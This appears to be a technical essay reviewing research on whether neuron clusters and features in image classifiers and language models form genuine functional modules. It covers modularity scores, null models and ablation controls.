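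### Two ways to turn a network into a graph

A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by links that can have weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a neural network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the link between two neurons in adjacent layers is weighted by the absolute value of their connection. The graph depends only on the size of the connections, so it is the same whatever data the network processes. Neurons in the same layer have no direct links, so they can only be close to each other through neurons in other layers.

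Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) use the neurons' activity instead in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They run a dataset through the network and link two neurons in the same layer according to how strongly their activations vary together. They also try links based on whether two neurons respond to the same small changes in the input, or have similar effects on the output. Neuroscientists build similar graphs from recordings of living neurons. Nearly every pair is somewhat correlated, so they usually delete links weaker than some threshold, as Nelson and Bonner (2020) explain in *Neuronal graphs*.

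The two kinds of graph can differ considerably. Two neurons with no connection between them may both respond to French text, which gives them a strong link in the activity graph. Removing the French text from the dataset may eliminate that link even though no weight has changed. Brains show a similar difference. According to *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (Zamani Esfahlani, Jo and colleagues, 2021), modules based on physical nerve fibers tend to be compact, while modules based on correlated activity spread across the whole brain.

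Correlations also constrain one another. If neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. An activity graph therefore contains many closely linked triples whether or not the network has modules.

### Modularity and the normalized cut

The most common score is the modularity *Q*, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004:

*Q* = Σ [ *l*ₛ / *L* − (*d*ₛ / 2*L*)² ], summed over the groups *s*

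*L* is the number of links in the graph, *l*ₛ is the number inside group *s*, and *d*ₛ is the group's total degree, or the number of link ends attached to its nodes. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is roughly the share we would expect if we cut every link in half and rejoined the ends at random. The group holds *d*ₛ/2*L* of the ends, and both ends of a link must be in the group for the link to lie inside it. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, call the sums of these two terms over all groups the edge contribution and the degree tax. In a weighted graph, total weights replace the counts.

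Putting every node in one group gives a *Q* of 0, and a division into *k* groups cannot score above 1 − 1/*k*. A graph's modularity is the highest *Q* of any division. Finding this maximum exactly is impractical for large graphs, so researchers use approximate methods. The popular Louvain algorithm starts with every node in its own group, then merges groups in random order as long as *Q* rises.

Filan and colleagues use the normalized cut, or n-cut, for which lower values mean more modular:

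n-cut = Σ (weight of links leaving group *s*) / *d*ₛ

The n-cut is the sum, over all groups, of the fraction of each group's link weight that goes to other groups. If *k* groups have equal total degree, the n-cut equals *k* − 1 − *kQ*, where *Q* is modularity, so either score can be calculated from the other. Filan and colleagues divide each network into 12 groups. A random division would have an n-cut of about 11, and their fully connected networks scored 10.2 to 10.4 before any training.

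### A ring with no modules

Arrange *n* identical nodes in a ring, link each one to its two neighbors, and cut the ring into *c* equal arcs. The ring has *n* links, of which *c* run between arcs, so the edge contribution is 1 − *c*/*n*. Each arc has 1/*c* of the link ends, so the degree tax is *c* × (1/*c*)², or 1/*c*. This gives:

*Q* = 1 − *c*/*n* − 1/*c*

With 100 nodes and 10 arcs, *Q* is 0.8. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) says that researchers usually take a score above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of modules. Yet all the nodes in the ring are equivalent, so moving all ten cuts one step around it produces different groups with the same score.

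In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004), Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral derive this formula and show that *Q* is highest, at 1 − 2/√*n*, when a plain ring is divided into √*n* arcs. Fortunato and Barthélemy find that this is very close to the highest *Q* any connected graph with the same number of links can reach.

Grids also have high modularity scores. For 10,000 nodes, Guimerà and colleagues' formulas for regular lattices give 0.98 for a ring, 0.91 for a square grid and 0.82 for a cubic grid. The score falls with more dimensions, so we should expect geometry to raise it less where representations vary in many independent directions. But some features have a very simple geometry, such as the loop of color names and the curve of years that Modell and colleagues found in language models.

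Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons that respond to color. Each responds most to one hue and less to nearby hues, and the preferred hues are spread evenly around the color wheel. A researcher links neurons whose activity is correlated above a threshold, set so that each neuron is linked to its five nearest neighbors on either side. The division with the highest *Q* then has about 18 groups and a *Q* of 0.89. Names like "orange module" and "teal module" would describe the groups fairly well, but the boundaries between groups would be arbitrary, because the neurons on either side of a boundary respond to almost the same hue.

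### Random points and random links

The same thing happens when the arrangement is irregular. Davis and Sethuraman (2016), in *Consistency of modularity clustering on random geometric graphs*, scatter points at random in a region, with no empty gaps, and link points that are close together. They then cut the region into *K* pieces. As the number of points grows and the linking distance shrinks (but not too quickly), the score approaches:

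*Q* → 1 − 1/*K* − Σ (share of piece − 1/*K*)²

A piece's share is the fraction of all link ends that belong to it. Ten equal pieces therefore score about 0.9, almost regardless of their shape. If the number of pieces can grow too, the highest score approaches 1. Davis and Sethuraman also prove that the best division into at most *K* pieces approaches a division with equal shares and the shortest possible boundaries, much like a cluster of soap bubbles. The "modules" found in a cloud of points with no clusters thus depend on the cloud's shape.

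For some other spatial graphs, McDiarmid and Skerman describe proofs in which one divides the space in advance, without using the links, and still gets a modularity score close to 1.

A simulation in *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* by Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues (2016) compared six networks with the same density of links. Three were built with two, four and eight modules, respectively. The others were a lattice, a random geometric network and a network with purely random links, none of which had built-in modules. The network with eight modules had the highest *Q*, but the lattice and the geometric network came next, ahead of the networks with two and four modules.

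Even random links can produce a high score. Guimerà and colleagues consider 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link, so each node has about four. This graph can typically be divided into seven groups with about 36 links inside each, compared with about 8 for a random division, which gives a *Q* of about 0.49. The graph has so many possible divisions that some, by chance, have far more links inside their groups than average.

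This effect fades as links become denser. For large random graphs with an average of *c* links per node, McDiarmid and Skerman give an upper bound of 3.06/√*c* on the highest *Q*, which is about 0.15 for 400 links per node. The effect of geometry can persist, since in Davis and Sethuraman's theorem the highest *Q* approaches 1 even if the number of neighbors per point grows without limit. These results don't carry over exactly to networks with weighted links, but they suggest that chance matters most in heavily pruned networks and thresholded activity graphs, while geometry can also matter in dense graphs.

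### How the best score can hide real modules

Maximizing *Q* can also miss modules that do exist. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 cliques, where each clique has five nodes that all link to one another, and a single link joins each clique to the next. Treating each clique as a module gives a *Q* of 0.876, but merging adjacent cliques in pairs raises *Q* to 0.888.

Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) explain why in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*. Merging two groups raises *Q* whenever the number of links between them exceeds the number expected under random rewiring, which is the product of their total degrees divided by 2*L*. Each clique has a total degree of 22 and the graph has 330 links, so the expected number is 22 × 22 / 660, or 0.73. A single link between two cliques is therefore enough for merging them to raise *Q*. As the graph grows,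 the expected number shrinks, so maximizing *Q* can merge larger and larger modules with their neighbors. This resolution limit can affect modules with fewer than about √(*L*/2) internal links, or roughly 700 in a graph with a million links, and larger ones if they have more links to the outside.

Many researchers multiply the degree-based penalty in the modularity score by a resolution parameter, so that higher values favor smaller groups. But *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) reports that often no value of the parameter recovers the known groups in realistic test graphs.

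Very different divisions can also have almost the same score. Good and colleagues show that if a graph has 20 equal modules, merging any two lowers *Q* by at most 0.005. Even if the modules form a simple chain, there are about 524,000 ways to merge neighbors, though merging many at once lowers the score noticeably. In three real metabolic networks, high-scoring divisions disagreed about which nodes belonged to the largest modules.

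The modularity score *Q* is more stable than the groups. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that deleting 1% of the links changes a graph's modularity by less than 0.02, yet a single link can determine whether the best division splits a group in two. Two researchers could therefore report nearly the same *Q* for a network and disagree about its modules.

Comparing *Q* across networks is also risky, because the highest possible score depends on size. A ring's score rises from 0.8 to 0.98 when it grows from 100 nodes to 10,000, so a larger model may have a higher *Q* than a smaller one without being more modular.

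### What each null model preserves

Subtracting the degree tax makes *Q* a comparison with random rewiring, but only for one fixed division. Researchers report the highest *Q* among an enormous number of divisions, and the best division of a randomly rewired graph also scores above zero. So they need to rewire the graph many times, maximize *Q* each time, and compare the results with the original maximum. Comparing the best division with random divisions of the same graph is not enough, because almost any graph would pass that test. McDiarmid and Skerman show that random divisions score below zero on average in every graph.

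The choice of null model then determines which explanations the comparison can rule out.

| Null model | What it preserves | Could it expose a smooth arrangement? |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewiring | Number of links per neuron | Rarely |
| Shuffling the weights within each layer | Each layer's distribution of weights | No |
| Simulated activity | The constraints that correlations place on one another | Only if nearby neurons are simulated as similar |
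| An untrained network given the same inputs | Architecture and correlations among inputs | Only if it exists without training |
| Rewiring that keeps link lengths similar | Links per neuron and the effect of distance | Yes |

Comparing a network with randomly rewired versions guards against mistaking a few highly connected neurons for a module. It also shows that the simplest ring's high score is not evidence of modules. Any graph in which every node has two links consists of rings, so the rewired versions score about as high. But the comparison would wrongly classify the 1,000 color neurons, which have ten links each, as strongly modular. They score 0.89, while McDiarmid and Skerman give an upper bound of 2/√10, or 0.63, for large random graphs with ten links per node.

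Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer and compare the trained network's n-cut with those of 50 shuffled copies. This tests whether the score comes only from having a few large weights among many small ones. Many of their trained networks have a lower n-cut than the shuffled copies, but so would a network with a smooth arrangement and no modules, such as one where the neurons in each layer form a line and each neuron connects only to the nearest few in the next layer. We could cut across these lines anywhere and get a low n-cut, while shuffling would scatter the connections and raise it.

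Activity graphs need a null model that accounts for how correlations constrain one another. Random rewiring treats links as independent, so it underestimates how many closely linked triples a correlation graph will contain. Zamani Esfahlani and colleagues suggest simulating the activity and computing correlations from it, or assuming that every pair has the same expected correlation. Assuming equal correlations does not remove the effect of a smooth arrangement, and simulation does so only if it makes nearby neurons behave similarly.

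Neurons in an untrained network may already form groups if, for example, neighboring pixels in the input images are strongly correlated. But training can also create a smooth arrangement. If the color ring appeared only during training, the trained network would score higher than the untrained one even though it had no modules.

### The example of brain networks

Neuroscientists have dealt with this problem for longer because brains have an obvious geometry. Long nerve fibers take up space and use energy, so most connections are short. Random rewiring creates far more long connections than any real brain has, and Zamani Esfahlani and colleagues call it "almost a straw man" as a comparison.

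Betzel and colleagues fitted a null model in which the probability of a connection falls with distance. They used brain scans from 30 adults, divided each brain into 1,014 regions, and linked two regions if the scans showed at least one fiber tract between them. In the modularity score, they replaced the number of links expected from each region's total link count with the number predicted by the distance model, so a group scored well only if it had more links than the distances between its regions would explain.

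The standard method found compact groups of nearby regions, while the new method found groups spread across the brain and joined by long connections. Zamani Esfahlani and colleagues similarly show that the standard null model tended to group regions in the same hemisphere, while one that preserved distance allowed groups to span both hemispheres.

This supports the view that distance accounts for much of what the standard method finds, but it doesn't show that brains lack modules. The new groups don't prove that brains have modules either, because maximizing *Q* returns groups even for data without modules. Betzel and colleagues offer better evidence than the score. Their modules were consistent across individuals, and in a separate dataset of people aged 8 to 22, one module appeared to change with age.

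This method is harder to apply to an artificial network, because its neurons usually have no physical positions. The investigator has to choose a measure of distance, and deriving it from the same correlations used to build the graph would be circular, since a null model based on those distances could account for real modules as well as false ones. For the color neurons, one could measure each neuron's preferred hue on separate inputs and fit a model in which links become less likely as hues differ more. If the likelihood of links fell more sharply at particular hues than this model predicts, the boundaries there would be real.

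### Checks on a modularity score

Before a high modularity score counts as evidence of modules, it should exceed the scores from a null model that preserves the property suspected of producing it. If that property is representation geometry, a null model that preserves only degrees or weights is too weak a test.

The groups should also be stable across runs. Betzel and colleagues ran the Louvain algorithm 500 times at each of 51 settings of the resolution parameter and chose the setting at which the runs agreed most. Recording how often each pair of nodes ends up in the same group also helps. With clear modules, this fraction is near 1 for pairs inside a group and near 0 for pairs in different groups. If the algorithm cut the 100-node ring into ten equal arcs at random positions, adjacent nodes would share a group in 90% of runs, nodes five steps apart in 50%, and nodes ten steps apart in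 none. This steady decline would show that the boundaries are arbitrary. Many researchers then cluster these fractions to get a single consensus division, but on the ring this would hide the problem, because the fractions form another ring and clustering them would again produce neat arcs.

However, a stable division isn't enough to show that modules exist. If points are scattered evenly in a long, thin rectangle, the best division into two groups cuts the rectangle across the middle. Repeated runs on a large sample should find nearly the same cut each time, even though the points are no sparser there than elsewhere.

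Finally, we need to test the groups' function with data that we didn't use to build the graph. Geometry and function can coincide, as in Guimerà and colleagues' example of European roads, whose modules correspond roughly to countries with their own languages and customs. We can't learn this from the roads alone, but we could check whether the language changes at the boundaries between modules.

Deleting the neurons in the "orange module" would probably damage the processing of orange, but that wouldn't be enough to show that the module is real. Deleting a group of the same size with its boundaries shifted halfway toward yellow would damage a different range of hues just as neatly. A removal experiment should therefore include shifted groups as controls. If the original boundaries are real, deleting the discovered group should separate one function from the rest more cleanly than deleting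 the shifted groups does.

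## Do clusters of neurons share a function?

The neurons in a cluster may not share a function, even when the network's modularity score is higher than a good null model would predict. Researchers have therefore deleted clusters to see what fails, generated inputs that activate them, and checked whether the neurons useful for a task are concentrated in a few clusters. To be independent of the clustering method, such a test must measure something that the method didn't select for. New data alone isn't enough, because neurons grouped for their correlated activity will probably be correlated on new inputs too.

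### The founding experiments

This line of research began in 2020 and 2021 with experiments on image classifiers, most of them tiny by current standards. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which two later papers superseded, studied networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The researchers trained each network, pruned it by removing 90% of its connections during further training, and searched for the four clusters with the lowest normalized cut. They then repeated the search on 320 copies of the network with the weights shuffled within each layer.

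Dividing the normalized cut by four gives the average share of a cluster's link weight that goes to other clusters. A random division into four clusters would give about 75%. The table shows this share for networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs. Half of the networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step.

| Images | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Link weight leaving a cluster | Same, shuffled copies |
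|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 7 of 10 | 50% | 51% |
| Digits | Yes | 10 of 10 | 46% | 51% |
| Clothing | No | 10 of 10 | 47% | 50% |
| Clothing | Yes | 10 of 10 | 43% | 50% |
| Photographs | No | 1 of 10 | 52% | 50% |
| Photographs | Yes | 9 of 10 | 46% | 50% |

Most of the networks were more clustered than all of their shuffled copies, but only by a few percentage points, and nearly half of the average cluster's link weight was still on links to neurons outside it. The paper describes the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Without dropout, five of the ten networks trained on photographs were less clustered than all of their shuffled copies.

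Another experiment makes it doubtful that the clusters reflect sub-tasks. The researchers trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels, which contain no meaningful parts to recognize. The networks that memorized the labels were all more clustered than their shuffled copies, and 47% of the link weight left the average cluster, the same as for networks trained on images of clothing. Networks that failed to learn random labels mostly resembled their shuffled copies. Clusters therefore seem to form when a network learns, even if it can only memorize answers. Each cluster may have memorized different images, but no one could have named that function in advance.

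Filan and colleagues trained networks on a task with two obvious parts. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could use different neurons for each digit. In a comparison task, both digits were always the same and the network only had to name the digit. Relative to their shuffled copies, networks trained on sums were more clustered than networks trained on matching digits, but in absolute terms they were not. Training on a simple mixture of two datasets gave ambiguous results. The method did work on larger networks. Six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were each more clustered than nearly all of their shuffled copies.

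### Deleting clusters from image classifiers

In a companion paper, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested what such clusters do. They clustered neurons by weights or by correlated activity, split each cluster by layer, and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

The researchers measured a group's importance by deleting it and recording the drop in accuracy on images not used in the clustering. In all five types of network, an unusually large share of the groups reduced accuracy more when deleted than nearly all of their random counterparts did. But in 13 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method, the groups reduced accuracy less on average than random ones. The clustering seems to pick out a few important groups and many unimportant ones.

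If a group of neurons handled a particular class, such as cats, deleting it should hurt performance on that class more than on others. Hod and colleagues measured the difference in damage between the most and least affected classes. In all 20 combinations, this difference was smaller on average for the clusters than for random groups. In VGG-16, a large ImageNet classifier, deleting a cluster did more damage than deleting a random group but spread it more evenly across classes, so the smaller differences can't all be due to clusters doing little damage.

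They also generated an image to excite each group as strongly as possible. If one image can excite all the neurons in a group, those neurons may detect related features. Clusters usually responded more strongly than random groups, and in a network trained on small photographs, activity-based clusters responded about twice as strongly. But activity-based clustering had already grouped neurons that respond to the same photographs, and such neurons will probably respond to the same generated image. For clusters based on weights, which are found without using images, the average advantage was never much above 20% and was absent in some networks.

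### Specialization in arbitrary groups

A group of neurons may not be a module even if deleting it hurts some classes more than others. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) trained classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes and divided a layer of 512 neurons into four groups. They assigned each class to the group that was most often the most active on its images, then deleted each group in turn.

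In an ordinary network, deleting a group lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points on its own classes and 22 points on the others. This gap of nearly 11 points looks like specialization, but the groups were arbitrary and had played no part in training. When Rossigneux and Haroun trained a network to send each image through only one of the four groups, the gap in the same layer was hardly any larger. (In the next layer, it was 18 points, against 7 in the ordinary network.)

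The gap in the ordinary network probably comes from how classes were assigned to groups. However a layer is divided, some groups will respond more strongly to some classes. If we assign each class to the group that responds to it most, deleting that group will tend to remove more information about its own classes than about other classes. A deletion experiment that matches groups to functions by their activity therefore needs a control that uses arbitrary groups matched in the same way.

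Rossigneux and Haroun also measured how much information the most active group gives about an image's class. With four groups, the maximum is 1.39 nats (a unit of information). The ordinary network reached 0.04, and training that concentrates connections inside the groups reached only 0.05, so clustering the weights added almost nothing in these classifiers. Their own method, which makes groups compete for images, reached 0.65. They describe an earlier study by Golechha and colleagues in which networks trained to have separable clusters also did not reliably become more specialized than ordinary ones.

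### Similar inputs or similar effects

These results may be weak partly because "having the same function" is ambiguous. Suppose two neurons both respond to a closed loop at the top of a digit, but one raises the score for 8 and the other raises the score for 9. They are similar upstream, in what activates them, but different downstream, in what they do. Two other neurons might be similar only downstream. One responds to a 7 with a crossbar and the other to a 7 without one, but both raise the score for 7.

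Lange and colleagues tested whether this distinction matters by clustering the neurons of 249 small digit classifiers in eight ways. Four upstream methods compared what drives the neurons, and four downstream methods compared the neurons' effects on the output or the training loss. Methods of the same kind usually produced similar clusters, but the upstream clusters had little in common with the downstream ones. Training made the two kinds only slightly more similar. Much of the similarity among the downstream methods' clusters also appeared in untrained networks, so it is poor evidence that training had created functional groups.

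This matters for safety because a monitor relies on what activates a group of neurons, while deletion relies on what the group does. If the two kinds of cluster differ as much in large models, a group that reliably activates on dangerous requests could be the wrong one to delete.

Dropout raised modularity (*Q*) more than the other training methods Lange and colleagues tried, because it made neurons in the same cluster behave almost identically. They had expected it to lower modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. The similarity within clusters may also explain why dropout helped so much in the table above.

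Near-copies also complicate deletion experiments. Suppose a layer contains ten copies of each of six feature detectors. Deleting one cluster removes all ten copies of one detector, while deleting ten random neurons almost certainly leaves some copies of every detector. The cluster would therefore look unusually important. It would have a real function, but it would be more like a single neuron with backups than a module whose parts work together.

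### How much separation produces specialization

The experiments so far looked for structure that had formed during training. Béna and Goodman instead built the structure in and varied it by degrees. In their 2021 version, each half of the network had 100 neurons, with 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the halves. If a fraction *p* of these connections exists, the modularity is:

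*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

*Q* reaches its maximum of 0.5 when no connections join the halves. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only when *Q* exceeded 0.49, or fewer than about 100 connections between the halves in each direction. On the third, it rose substantially from a *Q* of about 0.4, or roughly 1,100 connections. A network with a *Q* of 0.35 could have almost no functional specialization.

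Their choice of measures also shows how easily a part can appear to perform a task. To test whether each half could identify its own digit, they froze that half and trained a new output layer to read the digit from its activity. But the new layer could read the digit very well even when the half's internal weights were random, because the activity still carried so much information about the image. So they forced the information through just five neurons before reading it out. Their second measure searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best identified a digit and recorded which half they were in. The third tested how similar a half's activity stayed when only one of the two digits changed.

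In their 2025 version of the experiment, Béna and Goodman used a deletion test instead of searching for weights and got similar results. When they gave both digits to both halves, specialization depended mainly on the size of the halves and appeared when one half was too small to identify both digits alone. Large language models have enormous capacity but also an enormous amount to learn, so it isn't clear whether they face the same kind of pressure to specialize.

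Training a network on a task with separable parts doesn't necessarily produce a separate group of neurons for each part. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, networks trained on a memory task with two independent channels developed neurons that responded to a mixture of both, unless the training also pushed two groups of neurons to carry different information.

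### Grouping the neurons of a language model

In language models, researchers have mostly looked for clusters by dividing ordinary feed-forward blocks into experts after training. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) split the neurons of each block into groups and built routers to choose which groups to use for each input. The models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters.

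This shows that most neurons contribute little for any given input and that a router can predict which ones will matter, but it doesn't show that the groups correspond to tasks. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a version of the method that makes the role of geometry explicit. Like a router's score, a neuron's activation starts as the dot product of a weight vector and the hidden state, so neurons with similar input weights have similar activations before the nonlinear step.

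The method clusters neurons by their input weights and uses the average of those weights as the cluster's router vector, so a cluster's score is the average of its neurons' values before the activation function. Each cluster therefore responds to a region of hidden-state space by construction, whatever subjects or tasks fall in that region.

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) checked whether the groups match recognizable functions. They used 576 narrow tests covering three functions: 529 required choosing between two senses of a word, 39 required judging whether a statement of fact is correct, and 8 came from standard language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. For each test and layer, they found the 1% of neurons whose activations best predicted the correct answer. A group counted as specialized in a function if it held significantly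 more of the neurons found for that function than independent random placement would produce. The table shows the share of specialized groups in T5, a language model without built-in experts.

| Groups | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained model, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained model, clustered groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

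A quarter of the *random* groups in the trained model passed as specialists in word senses. The significance test assumes that word senses rely on independent sets of neurons, but one neuron is often good at many of them, so a few such neurons can make a random group look specialized. The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where clustering still made a clear difference, especially for facts and tasks.

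Geometry could explain much of that difference. The clustering groups neurons with similar activity, and such neurons are about equally good at predicting any given answer. Good predictors would therefore tend to end up in the same groups even if the groups had no function of their own. Zhang and colleagues grouped the untrained model's neurons only at random, so we don't know how specialized its groups would look if they were formed by clustering.

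### Disrupting the groups

Zhang and colleagues' next experiment was closer to an independent test. They ranked T5's groups by how well their neurons predicted answers on four datasets, added noise to the top-ranked groups, and measured accuracy on those datasets and five others. Disrupting 10% of the groups in the last four layers, or about 3% of all groups in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of random guessing. Accuracy also fell on the five new datasets, so the groups matter beyond the data used to select them.

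It is less clear what the groups are important for. All nine datasets are classification tasks in which the model picks one of a few labels, and the experiment didn't test whether the disrupted model could still recall facts or tell word senses apart. The groups could be specialized for classification or important for everything the model does.

Above about 6% disruption, adding noise to whole groups did more damage than adding it to the same number of individually chosen neurons, even when those were the best predictors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that neurons in a group cooperate. But groups of nearly identical neurons would produce the same result, because disrupting individually chosen neurons leaves some of their near-copies intact. A comparison with randomly chosen groups would have helped, but the reported controls all involved individual neurons.

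They also tested Switch Transformer, a model with built-in experts, by restricting which experts it could use in its last four layers and then fine-tuning it on seven language tasks. The average score was 73.2 without restrictions, 74.5 with only the specialized experts and 72.8 with an equal number of other experts. The specialized experts were better for these tasks, but after fine-tuning, the model could evidently perform almost as well with experts that didn't look specialized as it could without restrictions.

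### Features that fire together

Instead of neurons, researchers can cluster the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in hidden states, each of which has its own direction. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) tested whether features that are active in the same texts also have similar directions. It compares several measures of co-occurrence, of which the phi coefficient predicted the features' positions best:

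φ = (*n*₁₁*n*₀₀ − *n*₁₀*n*₀₁) / √(*a*₁*a*₀*b*₁*b*₀)

Here *n*₁₁ is the number of texts in which both features are active, *n*₀₀ is the number in which neither is, and *n*₁₀ and *n*₀₁ are the numbers of texts with only one of them. In the denominator, *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the numbers of texts with and without the first feature, and *b*₁ and *b*₀ are the corresponding numbers for the second.

Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 texts. If both are active in 50 texts, φ is 0.44, and if they are never active together, it is −0.11. Phi separates these cases much better than the simplest alternative, the percentage of texts on which the features agree. That percentage is 90% in the first case and 80% in the second, because both features are usually inactive.

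Features that fired together also lay close together, in regions that the paper calls lobes by analogy with the brain. A lobe for code and mathematics appeared with every measure of co-occurrence. This is good evidence that representation geometry reflects subject matter at a broad scale.

The lobes are weaker evidence of modules, because "functional" here means that their features are active in the same texts, not that they do something together. The null hypothesis, that related features are scattered evenly through the space, is easy to reject. If hidden states from code share a component, the features that reconstruct them will probably contain some of it and point in partly similar directions. The lobes could also be arbitrary divisions of a continuous cloud, like arcs of a ring.

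### Features of random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. (The paper was earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activate the feature.

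The scores were often similar for trained and random models, particularly the larger ones. They fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Interpretable features therefore don't require training, as long as the same token always enters the model as the same vector. A random network preserves enough of that vector for the autoencoder to find features that are easy to describe correctly, such as one that responds to a particular word.

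But in trained models, the features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Most features in random models responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. This difference is a better sign of learned structure than interpretability alone.

The result also affects how we should interpret feature clusters. In a random model, separate features might respond to the words "import" and "return". Both words are common in code, so the features would often fire in the same texts and could form a "code" cluster by co-occurrence. If the model kept its trained token vectors and only the other weights were random, the features might also have similar directions. Running the whole clustering analysis on random models would show how much of each lobe comes from vocabulary.

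In a 2026 follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used a trained language model but made part of the autoencoder random. They fixed the feature directions at random values, kept them close to random values, or fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing specific facts in the model by editing features.

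The editing result is the most troubling, because editing tests function. If partly random features pass that test as well as trained ones do, passing doesn't show that a feature is a natural unit of the model. But the constraint on training was milder than it sounds. In the version that kept directions close to random, each direction needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length could come from training. The other weights trained normally.

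Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance in the data. A map of feature clusters could therefore look complete but omit most of a model's rarer features, which might well include knowledge of a specific pathogen.

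### Which clusters passed an independent test

The weight-based clusters of Hod and colleagues come closest to meeting this standard. They formed the clusters without using images, tested the effect of deleting them on new images, and used random groups from the same layer as controls. By this standard, some clusters are unusually important, but that doesn't show that they have a specific function, and the same clusters failed the test for classes.

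T5's groups passed a different test, in which groups selected on four datasets were also important on five others. The test didn't measure unrelated abilities or compare the groups with random ones, so it supports calling them important for classification tasks but not calling them modules. *The Geometry of Concepts* shows that features that activate together also tend to lie close together, forming lobes. This finding concerns representation and doesn't establish what a lobe does.

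The two halves of Béna and Goodman's networks did specialize at the extreme, on several measures that don't depend on how the groups were found. But the researchers had built that division into the wiring. There is no comparable evidence that any of the discovered clusters has a named function, and none of these experiments used groups with shifted boundaries as controls.

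## What happens when a discovered module is removed

Ablation, or switching off part of a network to see what changes, is the most direct test of a discovered module. It can show that the model depends on the module, which routing records and clusters cannot. Showing that the module is specialized requires several measurements, and most ablation experiments on ordinary MoE models lack some of them.

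### What a drop in performance proves

Suppose a researcher removes parts of a model one at a time and tests it on three subjects. These scores are invented.

| Part removed | Biology | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Part A | 50% | 79% | 78% |
| Part B | 45% | 43% | 46% |
| Part C | 79% | 51% | 78% |
| Random part of the same size | 78% | 77% | 78% |

If the researcher tested only biology, part B would look like the best biology module, because removing it lowers the score by 35 points, compared with 30 for part A. The other columns show that every subject depends on part B. The standing committee that Wang, Xu and colleagues masked could also be a part that every subject depends on.

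Removing part A harms biology and barely affects coding. On its own, this might only mean that the biology test is easier to disrupt. But removing part C harms coding and barely affects biology, so a difference in how fragile the tests are can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is strong evidence of specialization, but it doesn't show that the parts have natural boundaries, because deleting the orange neurons and then the blue ones from the earlier color ring would also produce a double dissociation.

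Some tests are easier to disrupt than others. When Zhou and colleagues deleted a random 25% of the neurons in the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model's scores on two coding tests and a mathematics test fell to 0.61% or lower. On two Chinese exams, it scored only about 9 points lower than it did when they deleted the least important 25% instead. The likely reason for the difference is that one wrong token can ruin a program or a long calculation, while a multiple-choice question needs only a single letter. Someone who didn't know that the neurons were chosen at random might conclude that they formed a module for code and mathematics.

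A randomly chosen control should match the candidate module in size and in how often the model uses it on the test prompts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports that blocking one expert lowered the probability of words about time by 34%, blocking another lowered the probability of place words by 23%, and blocking a random expert had no effect. But the model uses at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer for each token, so a random expert would be idle about 99% of the time. Blocking the supposed experts for numbers and for connecting words also did almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

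Researchers also have to decide what replaces a removed module. In a mixture-of-experts model, setting an expert's output to zero removes its contribution to the layer. If researchers instead mask the expert before selection, the router picks the next-ranked expert, so the experiment measures how well that expert substitutes for the removed one.

### Turning experts down

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, looked for two kinds of expert in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. Their "domain experts" are those the router selects often and with high certainty on texts from a domain. Their "driver experts" are those whose routing scores most affect the model's predictions when changed slightly.

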